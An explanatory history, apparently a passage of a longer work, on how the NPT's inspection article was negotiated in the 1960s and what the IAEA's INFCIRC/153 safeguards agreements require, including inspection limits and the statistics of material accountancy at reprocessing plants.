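In the first two articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office), weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-weapon states get them, and non-weapon states promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them. Only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 count as weapon states, so there can never be more than five.

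Article III.1 of the NPT obliges each non-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept the safeguards it sets out. Inspectors have no right to enter until that agreement takes effect. The safeguards must cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or under its control anywhere else, whether or not the material is inside a major plant. Non-weapon states that join the treaty can no longer put an imported reactor under safeguards while keeping inspectors out of one they built themselves, as governments could before the NPT.

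The word "peaceful" in Article III.1 narrows the obligation by leaving out military uses that involve no explosion. In March 1968, after press reports that the treaty would stop the supply of fuel for nuclear submarines, the United States announced that a nuclear-powered submarine was not a weapon and that safeguards would not apply to its fuel.

The other phrase matters more for reactor safety. Under III.1, inspection is for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the state is keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors went to far more countries under the NPT than they ever had under the Statute, but the NPT did not have them check safety, which the Statute had also made their job. The phrase was probably not meant to exclude safety inspectors. When it appeared in a draft of September 1967, American officials counted it among the points that met the concerns of their Western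 European allies, who wanted inspection kept narrow. A state could still have accepted safety inspectors under another agreement, but the treaty gave it no reason to.

Article III.2 applies to every party, including the weapon states. It bars them from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing, using or producing weapon-usable material, to any non-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. This covers sales to countries outside the treaty, so a government that refused to join would still have to accept inspectors at a reactor it bought from a member. The rule works only if suppliers join the treaty or follow its export rules anyway. France, a large supplier, did not join until 1992, but promised in 1975 to follow the treaty's rules in its exports.

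Non-weapon states got several protections in return for accepting inspection. Article III.3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires that safeguards not hamper economic or technological development or trade in nuclear goods. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article does not rule out any stage of the fuel cycle, so a non-weapon state may enrich uranium or separate plutonium under safeguards. According to Goldschmidt, Germany, Italy and Japan read the bargain as prohibiting nuclear explosions and allowing everything that was not prohibited.

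Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline for results and gives nobody a right to check compliance. Article III.4, by contrast, required a state that joined at the start to begin talks with the Agency within 180 days and have an agreement in force within 18 months of beginning them. In the terms used earlier, Article VI imposes only a duty, while Article III also provides a right of inspection and, through the agreements it requires, a detailed standard.

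### From a vague draft to a blank page

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, and the following year an eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva took up the idea of a non-proliferation treaty, though France refused to take its seat. The American draft of August 1965 asked all parties to "cooperate in facilitating the application" of safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent body. Bunn (2006), a lawyer who negotiated for the United States, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that the head of his delegation admitted to the conference that this obligation was imprecise. The first Soviet draft, a month later, did not mention safeguards, according to the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*.

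Neither superpower's opening position included compulsory inspection. The American Atomic Energy Commission and its supporters in Congress objected strongly to the weak wording. In March 1966 Soviet delegates said they would consider IAEA safeguards, and in July the Americans said non-weapon states should be obliged to accept them or something equivalent.

Soviet leaders cared most about West Germany. They feared that an American plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force would give it access to nuclear weapons, and they would not settle much else until the United States abandoned the plan, which it did at the end of 1966. In turn, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to American weapons on allied territory and to consultation within NATO about their use. The question of who would inspect West Germany remained.

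West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already had their own inspectors, from Euratom. Euratom legally owned the fissionable material that its members used for peaceful purposes, and even officials of the host country needed its permission to enter four of its facilities. The West German and Italian governments did not want IAEA inspectors as well, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union replied that Euratom inspection would amount to Germans inspecting themselves.

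American officials understood the Soviet point, although the United States had accepted Euratom's safeguards in place of the Agency's in 1958. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, said publicly that he did not doubt Euratom's inspections and that the difficulty was convincing 120 other countries. Another official warned that others might copy Euratom and set up a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom".

The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested a solution modelled on company accounts. Euratom's inspectors would be like a firm's own bookkeepers, who keep the daily records, and the IAEA's would be like outside auditors, who periodically check the bookkeepers' work. In March 1967 the Americans turned this into a draft under which the IAEA would verify the effectiveness of other inspection systems. If Euratom and the IAEA could not agree on how to do this within three years,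 ordinary IAEA safeguards would apply. The allies called this deadline the "guillotine". Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, thought the draft acceptable, but the rest of his coalition government rejected it.

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations gave the conference identical drafts of the treaty with Article III left blank. (Bunn's memoir puts this in 1966, but Timerbaev's date fits the official American record, in which the two sides were negotiating the missing article that same week.)

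### The draft that nobody admitted writing

Bunn and Timerbaev had meanwhile been trying to work out a text in private. On a trip by mountain railway above Montreux, Timerbaev suggested that states should be able to make their safeguards agreements with the Agency "either individually or together with other states". This wording let the Euratom countries negotiate as a group, but because it did not name Euratom, the Soviet Union would not have to recognise it. There was a precedent in the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which neither superpower had written. Signed in February 1967, it already let its members accept safeguards through joint agreements.

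Bunn drafted an article from the Latin American text, the Agency's own safeguards rules, earlier American proposals, the auditor idea and Timerbaev's phrase. Neither side had authority to agree to it. Bunn's instructions forbade him to go beyond the existing American position, and he could not ask Washington for new ones without alerting officials who opposed any concession that disadvantaged Euratom. Two Americans and two Soviets therefore agreed that the Americans would report the text home as a Soviet draft and the Soviets would report it as an American one. William Foster, who headed the American delegation, privately told Rusk the truth.

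According to Timerbaev, this nearly went wrong when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the text with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. The ambassador called it the "Roshchin plan", after the chief Soviet delegate, while Gromyko called it the "Foster plan". The ambassador's report caused great confusion in Washington. An official American history of the negotiations, originally secret and released by the U.S. Department of State in 2018, describes the text that Roshchin handed over on 1 September 1967 as a "Soviet compromise".

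The allies objected to it anyway. The West Germans complained that the draft covered buildings as well as material, and that Euratom might not be able to use the new clause because it was not a "state". They also feared that the treaty would freeze the Agency's existing safeguards rules, and that France could escape control altogether if the dispute broke up Euratom. Italian officials said their constitution did not allow treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Japanese industry wanted inspectors to follow only the flow of material.

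On 2 November the Americans rewrote the first sentence. Instead of promising to accept "IAEA safeguards", a state would promise to accept safeguards as set out in an agreement with the IAEA. This postponed the argument over what inspectors could do in Euratom countries to a later negotiation that would include Euratom. The change suited the Euratom governments, but Gromyko suspected it was another way to let Euratom countries inspect themselves. In early December the NATO allies were still divided over three wordings, and the Italian representative could not support any of them.

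By then some American officials were ready to give up on binding safeguards. Philip Farley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, proposed replacing Article III with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that inspectors would see only the plants a state had declared, that a government determined to build a bomb could hide its work or leave the treaty, and that the United States and the Soviet Union did not need safeguards for their own security. He did not think a "marginal additional assurance" was worth antagonising Germany and Italy.

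The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that safeguards were mainly for non-weapon states, which needed to know that their rivals were keeping their promises. It gave the example of Egypt, which would remain suspicious of Israel until someone inspected Israel's plants, and called such suspicions one of the main pressures towards proliferation. It also argued that President Johnson had publicly committed himself, that Congress's atomic energy committee wanted safeguards, and that dropping them after so much effort would look like a defeat. The British thought that the parties were "within a comma of agreement". Rusk did not adopt Farley's proposal.

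The Soviet Union gave way in January 1968. Roshchin asked for a formal assurance that any safeguards agreement would let the Agency satisfy itself that no diversion was taking place, and the Americans supplied one. On 18 January the two countries presented separate but identical drafts with Article III complete. American diplomats guessed that Moscow had decided delay would hurt the treaty's chances. They also thought that China's bomb and the 1967 war in the Middle East had given Soviet leaders reasons beyond controlling Germany to want a treaty.

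The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968, and it opened for signature on 1 July. According to Bunn, Soviet and American negotiators had found inspection the hardest question. He does not mention reactor accidents in his account.

### What persuaded them

Governments had several reasons to accept inspection, but the evidence for these reasons is uneven. Most of it is what diplomats told American officials, who were trying to persuade them to accept the treaty.

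The treaty's defenders stressed assurance about rivals most, and there is good evidence that some governments wanted it. In Geneva, the Egyptian and Swedish delegates pressed for compulsory inspection. According to Goldschmidt, the Soviet government's main aim in the negotiation was to have the IAEA verify that West Germany had no weapons. Once it was sure of that, it was willing to open its own allies' plants to inspection, though the allies do not seem to have been pleased. West Germany and Italy wanted the treaty to take effect only once enough of the countries with advanced nuclear industries had joined, which makes sense if they feared being bound while competitors were free.

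Inspections reassure a state only if its rival will be inspected too. India worried mainly about China, which already had the bomb and was denouncing the treaty, and inspections in Pakistan would not have reduced that threat. When Indian officials raised this, the Americans replied that absolute security against China was unattainable, even for an India with its own weapons, and that disarmament was the best hope. India did not join. Israel, which also never joined, had neighbours with no bomb programme worth inspecting. Rusk told the Israeli foreign minister that no Arab state would have a nuclear capability in the foreseeable future. He meant this as a reason to sign, since the treaty would keep things that way, but an Israeli planner could have concluded that there was little to gain from signing.

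Fuel was a more practical concern. The United States had agreed to supply Euratom until 1995, and Article III.2 would have obliged it to stop if Euratom and the IAEA failed to reach agreement. Belgium and the Netherlands asked Washington what would happen in that case. The Americans called it a "largely theoretical possibility", while Britain said that supplies could continue as long as the talks went on in good faith. Timerbaev writes that in early 1967 the United States announced it was holding back a shipment for West German power plants, which caused resentment in the Euratom countries. A year later, American officials drafting a letter on future supplies wanted to add a line about the expected safeguards agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission warned that this might look like a threat and discourage the Europeans from joining the treaty, and Rusk left it out.

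Most governments understood without being threatened that they could lose fuel if they refused inspection. But the threat did not always work. When Canada, India's main nuclear supplier, warned that staying out might harm relations, Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy programme, reacted angrily.

Industrial countries also wanted a promise that nobody would keep them out of any part of the nuclear business. Article IV mattered most to West Germany, Italy and Japan. Brandt insisted that the treaty must not restrict peaceful nuclear technology, and Bunn thought the Germans would not have joined if they had been told they could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Switzerland stated on record its understanding that uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for civil purposes remained lawful, and neither superpower disagreed. West Germany's later actions support this explanation.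 It signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium by centrifuge in the week that the NPT came into force, and started up a pilot plutonium plant the same year.

Poorer countries instead hoped for help in developing nuclear energy, a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them, and disarmament by the countries that had the weapons. They got a general commitment to co-operate in Article IV and a commitment in Article V to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which could be used to dig canals, for example. No service to provide these explosions was ever set up. The United States gave up its own civil explosions in 1973, and Article V soon became obsolete.

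Protection by a superpower mattered a lot to some governments. West German officials worried that NATO members would be free to leave the alliance from 1969, while the NPT would bind Germany for at least 25 years. They asked President Johnson to declare publicly that he considered it necessary to maintain the alliance. His officials offered to reaffirm NATO commitments when the NPT was signed, but this did not satisfy the West Germans. Australia's prime minister said in April 1968 that he wanted a complete guarantee against nuclear attack, though his foreign ministry then told the Americans that guarantees were not an issue.

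Countries outside the alliances got a weaker promise of protection. On 19 June 1968 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 255, under which the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against a state that had none. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained (Shaker, 1980, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Any permanent member could veto action, and the countries that most needed protection from a nuclear neighbour could see that this weakened the promise.

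The great powers pressured states without nuclear weapons as well as protecting them. Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor in December 1967 urging him to accept the inspection article. In separate talks on renouncing force, Moscow offered that if West Germany joined the NPT, it would drop a demand that the country forswear nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt describes a conference of non-weapon states that August as bitter and resentful after months of pressure from the great powers. Pressure alone could not produce a signature, though, and the United States failed with India, Israel and Brazil despite considerable effort.

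### The weapon states' offers

Several industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. These countries were about to compete for reactor sales with American and British firms, whose plants would not be inspected. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

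Inspections in weapon states could not verify much. A weapon state may lawfully move uranium from a power station to a weapon, so an inspector who discovered this would not have found a violation. The weapon state also decided which plants to exclude. Goldschmidt compared this to a traveller choosing which suitcases customs officers may open, and doubted that the Agency would spend much on inspections with so little practical value.

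The offers reduced the commercial disadvantage and made the treaty easier to defend at home. Brandt called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Canada had earlier told its allies that it would drop its demand for equal inspection if the Americans and British made such an offer, because the Soviet Union would never accept inspection. But when the NATO allies met on 6 December, four days after Johnson spoke, West Germany was still asking for further assurances and Italy still had reservations about every draft. Japan welcomed the American offer but kept asking for a general review of safeguards. The governments that mattered most were waiting to see what inspection would involve.

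The Euratom countries could wait because nobody could make them ratify. Under Article III.4, a state that joined late had to begin its safeguards talks by the day it deposited its ratification, so it could negotiate for as long as it liked before ratifying. Foster had pointed this out to Washington as an advantage of the text, since the Euratom countries could withhold ratification "if negotiations became sticky". The European Commission advised its members to do this. Washington preferred a delay to formal reservations, which other states might copy.

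The tactic worked very well. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after long parliamentary debates about freedom for their civil industries. Bunn says the delay gave the Euratom countries enough leverage to protect Euratom's position when the IAEA drew up the detailed rules, INFCIRC/153, in the early 1970s. Goldschmidt thought the treaty would have lost all its political value without these three countries, and their governments presumably thought so too. They therefore had unusual influence over the terms of their own inspection. Because they had helped to make the system tolerable before they ratified, they gave up less sovereignty than the wording of Article III.1 suggests.

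### The charge of discrimination

Critics of the NPT complained that it dealt seriously only with "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of weapons to new countries, and not with what Homi Bhabha called "vertical" proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals. Sarabhai told the American ambassador that it put no limit on the weapon states' striking power, denied India the full use of nuclear technology, and left China free to build up its forces. Brazil's foreign minister accused the superpowers of a policy of monopoly. Even France, which the treaty recognised as a weapon state, objected that it only stopped unarmed countries from arming themselves.

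Inspection made the inequality worse. Non-weapon states had to keep proving that they were honoring their promise, while nobody checked whether the weapon states were negotiating in good faith. Romania was the only Soviet ally at Geneva that wanted effective controls on both groups of states.

Among other answers, American diplomats told Romania that the Soviet Union would refuse any treaty that required it to accept inspection, and that inspecting Soviet civil plants would not make Romania safer. This is a fair reply about verification, because the treaty did not require weapon states to give up their weapons, so counting their civil uranium would prove nothing. It does not answer the complaint that states without nuclear weapons bear the whole burden of being inspected.

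Brazil and India also wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as moving earth. Rusk told the Brazilian foreign minister that he could not see how a device that could move a mountain differed from one that could remove a city. The Americans had a much stronger argument on this point. In May 1974 India exploded what it described as a peaceful device, made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

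The objectors were closer to being right about disarmament. The Americans told India that Article VI balanced the sacrifice of the non-weapon states, and that naming specific measures in it would halt the negotiations. Naming them may well have done so, but leaving them out left governments with an obligation that is hard to breach. The two superpowers did agree to limit and later cut their arsenals, but New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. At the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, the five weapon states worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft conclusions, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The conference was the third in a row to end without agreed conclusions, this time mainly because Iran and the United States disagreed over a passage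 about Iran.

Few countries have let their resentment keep them out of the NPT, which has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Most governments evidently prefer an unequal treaty to none, or at least see little advantage in leaving it.

### Who had a bomb to give up?

Most of those 191 parties gave up very little. A country with no reactors, few physicists and no money for a weapons programme could easily promise not to make a bomb and accept inspection of nuclear material it did not have. Others had already lost the option of building one, because peace treaties after the Second World War barred Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland from nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union controlled the nuclear work of its Warsaw Pact allies. The number of parties is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to persuade countries to accept inspection.

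A better guide is a list that American officials drew up in February 1968. Italy had proposed that the treaty take effect only after the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity had ratified it. The United States replied that this could give a veto to eleven governments: West Germany, East Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Israel, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa. Canada is missing, perhaps because nobody doubted that it would join. Otherwise this is a reasonable list of the non-weapon states that had, or would soon have, a serious nuclear industry.

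East Germany had no real choice. India and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa joined only in 1991, after building a few bombs and dismantling them. The other seven states had all accepted inspection by 1977. Five of them were American allies. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, so an alliance cannot have been necessary, though it is hard to say how much we can conclude from two cases.

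The three states that stayed out all felt exposed to hostile neighbours and lacked a nuclear-armed ally they trusted to protect them. The seven that accepted either had such an ally or did not face a hostile neighbour alone, and most had large civil industries that depended on foreign fuel or hoped to sell abroad. Technical ability does not explain the difference, since India was probably no more capable of making a bomb in 1968 than West Germany or Japan.

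Even the seven kept more of the option to build a bomb than "renounce" implies. Australia, which was also deciding whether to sign, did not want to be behind India or Japan if either suddenly withdrew from the treaty. In April 1968 it asked an American team how far it could go towards a weapon without breaking the treaty. The team said that under safeguards it could enrich uranium, stockpile fissionable material and do laboratory research on plutonium metal, but that it could not build a prototype bomb. Japan and West Germany had similar freedom, and both went on to build enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection. They could keep most of the skills and much of the material they would need for a bomb if they changed their minds.

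## What does INFCIRC/153 oblige a state to do, and how is it checked?

The NPT obliged non-weapon states to accept inspection but left the details to agreements they would sign with the Agency. In April 1970, a month after the treaty came into force, the Board set up a Safeguards Committee to work out what those agreements should contain. Any member of the Agency could take part, whether or not it had joined the NPT, and nearly 50 did. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), the committee held 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 and settled every difficult point without a vote.

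In *Safeguards*, a collection of short accounts by five negotiators, Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, described four groups of states. Countries that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result because the treaty set them deadlines. The Euratom countries had signed but would not ratify until they had seen acceptable terms. Industrial countries outside any regional body, such as Japan, were also holding back, and wanted to be sure that Euratom would not be treated better than they were. Countries that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying for inspections under a treaty they had not joined, and some developing countries that had joined did not want to pay either. The committee satisfied them by charging safeguards to the Agency's regular budget while holding the poorer members' share at about its 1971 level.

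According to Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five, his colleagues in Japanese industry and government had wanted safeguards to deter diversion by making detection likely, without becoming "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". They wanted the Agency to rely heavily on each country's own accounts and on statistics, and to treat inspectors' visits as one source of information among several, perhaps not the most reliable. It would divide the industry into blocks and measure what passed between them, so that companies could keep their secrets inside each block. Above all, they wanted it to treat every country alike. Imai thought the text included most of this, but he admitted that delegates had sometimes agreed to a passage without agreeing on what it meant, partly because the technical experts had run out of time.

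These accounts are favorable, as one would expect from negotiators writing in the Agency's own magazine just after they had succeeded. Ozga (2001) used the committee's records in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* and found harder bargaining. Japan proposed abolishing unannounced inspections and having inspectors read the state's instruments instead of bringing their own. Italy wanted to leave blueprints out of the information states had to supply. The committee rejected these proposals, which would have left large gaps in the safeguards, but it limited the inspectors in some way in almost every part of the text.

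The Board approved INFCIRC/153 in April 1971. The corrected version, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), has 116 numbered paragraphs on what an agreement should provide. The agreements states have signed under the NPT are almost identical.

### What the state has to declare

Paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153 repeats the NPT's rule that safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear material. Under paragraph 41, the Agency keeps a single inventory for the whole country, wherever the material came from. The Agency's earlier system, INFCIRC/66 from 1965, works item by item. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2013) explains that the state notifies the Agency when it receives a reactor or a batch of fuel that it has promised to put under safeguards, and the Agency then follows that item and any nuclear material the state makes with it. Safeguards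 under this earlier system do not cover anything else in the country.

"All" has some exceptions. Mines and ore are outside the system (paragraph 33), and full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich (paragraph 34). Before that stage, the state only has to report imports and exports. The United States and the Secretariat had wanted full safeguards to start earlier, with the uranium concentrate that ore-processing plants produce, but according to Ozga, South Africa flatly refused. A state can also have small amounts exempted, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium (paragraph 37). It may withdraw material from safeguards for submarine fuel, a use the NPT allows, after arranging the timing and reporting with the Agency (paragraph 14). The Agency has no right to approve the military work or to learn anything secret about it.

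The state must set up and run a national accounting system for everything else (paragraphs 7 and 32). The system divides nuclear plants into *material balance areas*, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The Agency checks the accounts and takes its own measurements. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained that keeping the accounts itself would have taken far more staff than the Agency had, and put them deeper inside the plants than anyone wanted. INFCIRC/153 thus met Japan's demand for equal treatment by giving every country the arrangement that American officials had first proposed for Euratom.

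The state must also supply *design information* for each plant, covering its purpose and capacity, its general layout, the route that nuclear material takes through it and the operator's methods of measurement (paragraph 43). Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description (paragraph 48). If the state considers a document especially sensitive, Agency staff have to read it on the state's premises (paragraph 8). The Statute lets the Agency reject designs for assisted projects, but INFCIRC/153 does not. The Agency may use the information only to plan its safeguards, so the state can go ahead with a plant even if its layout makes inspection difficult.

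The state's initial report lists all the material under safeguards and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect (paragraph 62). The state then reports each change to the material in an area within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking (paragraph 63). The Agency may therefore not learn of a movement on the first day of a month until about two months later. If an unusual incident suggests that more than an agreed amount of material has gone missing, the state must report it without delay (paragraph 68).

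### What inspectors may see

INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection. *Ad hoc* inspections verify the initial report and check material entering or leaving the country (paragraph 71). *Routine* inspections compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material itself (paragraph 72). The Agency can ask for a *special* inspection when it considers the information it has inadequate to do its job (paragraph 73).

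During routine inspections, inspectors may see only the records and *strategic points*, the places where they can most easily measure, contain or watch nuclear material (paragraph 76). At a reprocessing plant, these points might include the tank in which the operator measures dissolved fuel on arrival and the store that holds the finished plutonium, but not the chemical process in between. The state and the Agency choose the points for each plant and record them in "subsidiary arrangements", which also set how often inspectors visit. These arrangements are confidential and, according to Rockwood, do not need the Board's approval. Outsiders can therefore read the general rules in each country's agreement, but not the rules for a particular plant.

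INFCIRC/153 also limits how much time inspectors can spend at work. Paragraph 80 allows at most 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, counting one day as up to eight hours' access by one inspector. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the ceiling is:

inspector-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". The ceiling for such a plant is never below 450 inspector-days. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Enriched uranium counts by the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 90 percent counts as 0.81 and a kilogram of 4 percent reactor fuel as 0.0016. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year has a ceiling of about 2,700 inspector-days, enough to keep seven inspectors there every day of the year. A site with no more than five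 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year (paragraph 79).

The ceiling thus allows a lot of inspection where the material is most dangerous, and the Agency can pool inspection days across all plants of the same class in a country. But it must still keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require (paragraph 78), and inspect less where a country's own accounting works well (paragraph 81). Imai wondered whether the committee would have written these paragraphs differently with more time.

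States also kept the rights over inspectors that the Board had conceded in 1961, including the right to refuse an inspector and to send officials along on inspections (paragraphs 9 and 89). Refusals go to the Board only if they are repeated and impede inspections. Most plants still get a week's notice of a routine inspection, but those that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent may get only 24 hours (paragraph 83). The Agency may make some routine inspections without notice, although where practicable it should periodically tell the state roughly when to expect them (paragraph 84).

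Paragraph 5 requires the Agency to protect commercial secrets and bars it from passing on what it learns, except to the Board and to staff who need the information for safeguards. Read literally, this would stop an inspector who noticed a corroded pipe from telling the Agency's safety experts. INFCIRC/153 covers reactor safety mainly through rules for inspectors. They must not affect the safety of a plant (paragraph 87), and the state tells the Agency which health and safety rules they have to follow (paragraph 44).

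### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

Most discrepancies never reach the Board. In 1982, the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. The IAEA (1983) reported that its checks turned up numerous anomalies every year, but that most were minor and usually caused by printing errors, misunderstandings, measurement errors or broken instruments. The Agency asks the state to explain a discrepancy, and the state has to answer (paragraph 69).

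If the answer is not good enough, the Agency can seek a special inspection. It must consult the state at once, and it needs the state's agreement to see anything beyond the usual places (paragraph 77). If the state refuses, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which may decide that access is "essential and urgent". The state must then comply without delay, even if it has begun proceedings to dispute the request (paragraph 18). This power is strong on paper, but special inspections acquired a reputation as confrontational and suitable only when a Director General had a compelling case to put to the Board, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

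Under paragraph 19, the Board need only find that the Agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. It does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, or even that any material is missing, so a state cannot avoid a finding simply by shutting inspectors out or withholding evidence. The Board may then use the Statute's penalties, including a report to the Security Council, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state can take other disputes about its agreement to binding arbitration, but not this finding (paragraph 22).

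Paragraph 19 permits these steps without requiring them, so the response depends largely on how the Board's members vote. By 1983, the Director General had twice told the Board that the Agency was temporarily unable to give the necessary assurance. Both cases concerned INFCIRC/66 agreements, and the Agency resolved both.

### Material accountancy

The Agency's main technical method is bookkeeping, which paragraph 29 calls "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance". From time to time the operator measures all the nuclear material in an area, and the Agency checks the result against the books:

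material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 390 and has 108 left at the end, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. This figure is rarely exactly zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because every weighing and chemical analysis contains some error, and some material sticks in pipes or goes out with the waste. It can be negative. For each area, the Agency's formal conclusion is the amount unaccounted for over a period, with its margin of error (paragraph 30).

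Nuclear material suits this method unusually well. According to the 1983 booklet, inspectors can detect and measure it far more easily than poison gas, bacteria or conventional explosives, and in the early years it was scarce and only a few countries had any.

Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of being caught. The committee did not put a number on either phrase. The Agency did so later, and gave the Board its figures in the safeguards report for 1977. It set a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for the material a bomb maker would lose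 in manufacture.

Whether detection is "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The Agency's advisers estimated seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The Agency aims to detect a diversion within one to three times that period, which for separated plutonium meant two to three weeks. The IAEA uses these figures to judge its chances of detecting a diversion, but it called them provisional guidelines and acknowledged that choosing them took policy judgements as well as physics. They are not binding, unlike a state's duty to keep accounts.

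At most reactors, accounting for nuclear material is largely a matter of counting large fuel assemblies. One assembly from an ordinary power reactor contains at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium, so an inspector who finds one missing has noticed the loss before the state has enough for a bomb. Plants that process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas are much harder to check.

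Consider an idealised reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate. The operator takes one full inventory a year. The booklet put measurement uncertainty at such plants at around 1 percent of the material measured, which gives the yearly balance a standard error of:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

If nobody has taken anything, the amount unaccounted for will vary around zero with this spread. To avoid accusing honest operators too often, the Agency sets an alarm level that chance alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. A theft of exactly 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of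 an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 260 kg

This is more than 30 significant quantities. A state that took 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Even if better instruments halved the measurement error, the detectable loss would still be about 130 kilograms, or 16 significant quantities.

The Agency knew about this problem. In a 1983 booklet, it argued that setting a technically unachievable target would be unreasonable, and noted that no large plant of this kind was yet under safeguards. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, it had already accepted a goal of up to five significant quantities. It had a fair argument for this, since a state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or put it through a reactor, which would give the Agency another chance to notice. That argument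 does not work for separated plutonium.

Taking the balance more often makes smaller losses detectable, because less material passes through the plant between balances. With monthly balances, the idealised plant would handle about 670 kilograms each time, and the detectable loss in any one month would fall to about 22 kilograms. With weekly balances, the detectable loss in any one week would be about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity.

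A full inventory, however, means stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, often for more than ten days. Most operators would resist doing this more than once or twice a year. Under "near-real-time accountancy", which the Agency was studying in 1983, the operator uses instruments already in the plant to estimate how much material is in process while production continues.

Twelve monthly balances, each tested with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years when nothing was diverted. If the Agency raised the alarm level to bring the yearly rate back to 5 percent, the detectable monthly loss would rise to nearly 30 kilograms. A state could also take a little each month. If the measurement errors in different months are independent, they partly cancel, and the Agency could detect a total loss of about 76 kilograms over the year. But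 if one badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, the detectable yearly loss returns to about 260 kilograms. These figures also leave out the error in measuring the material still inside the pipes and tanks, which does not shrink when the operator measures more often.

Seals and cameras avoid some of these problems because they do not measure anything. If a seal on a store is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. In the early 1980s, automatic cameras photographed spent-fuel ponds at short intervals, and an inspector who reviewed the film every two or three months could notice a missing assembly in time. At some larger plants, the Agency also kept inspectors on site to watch the plutonium move. But it could not calculate how much these measures added to the chance of detection, so it had no figure for the overall chance of detection at a plant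 that used them. The Agency also needed the state's agreement to fix seals or install equipment (paragraph 75).

A state with many plants could also take less than a significant quantity from each. The booklet dismissed this as unattractive because so many people would have to co-operate, and added that guarding against it would require inspections that no government would accept.

### Compared with the earlier system

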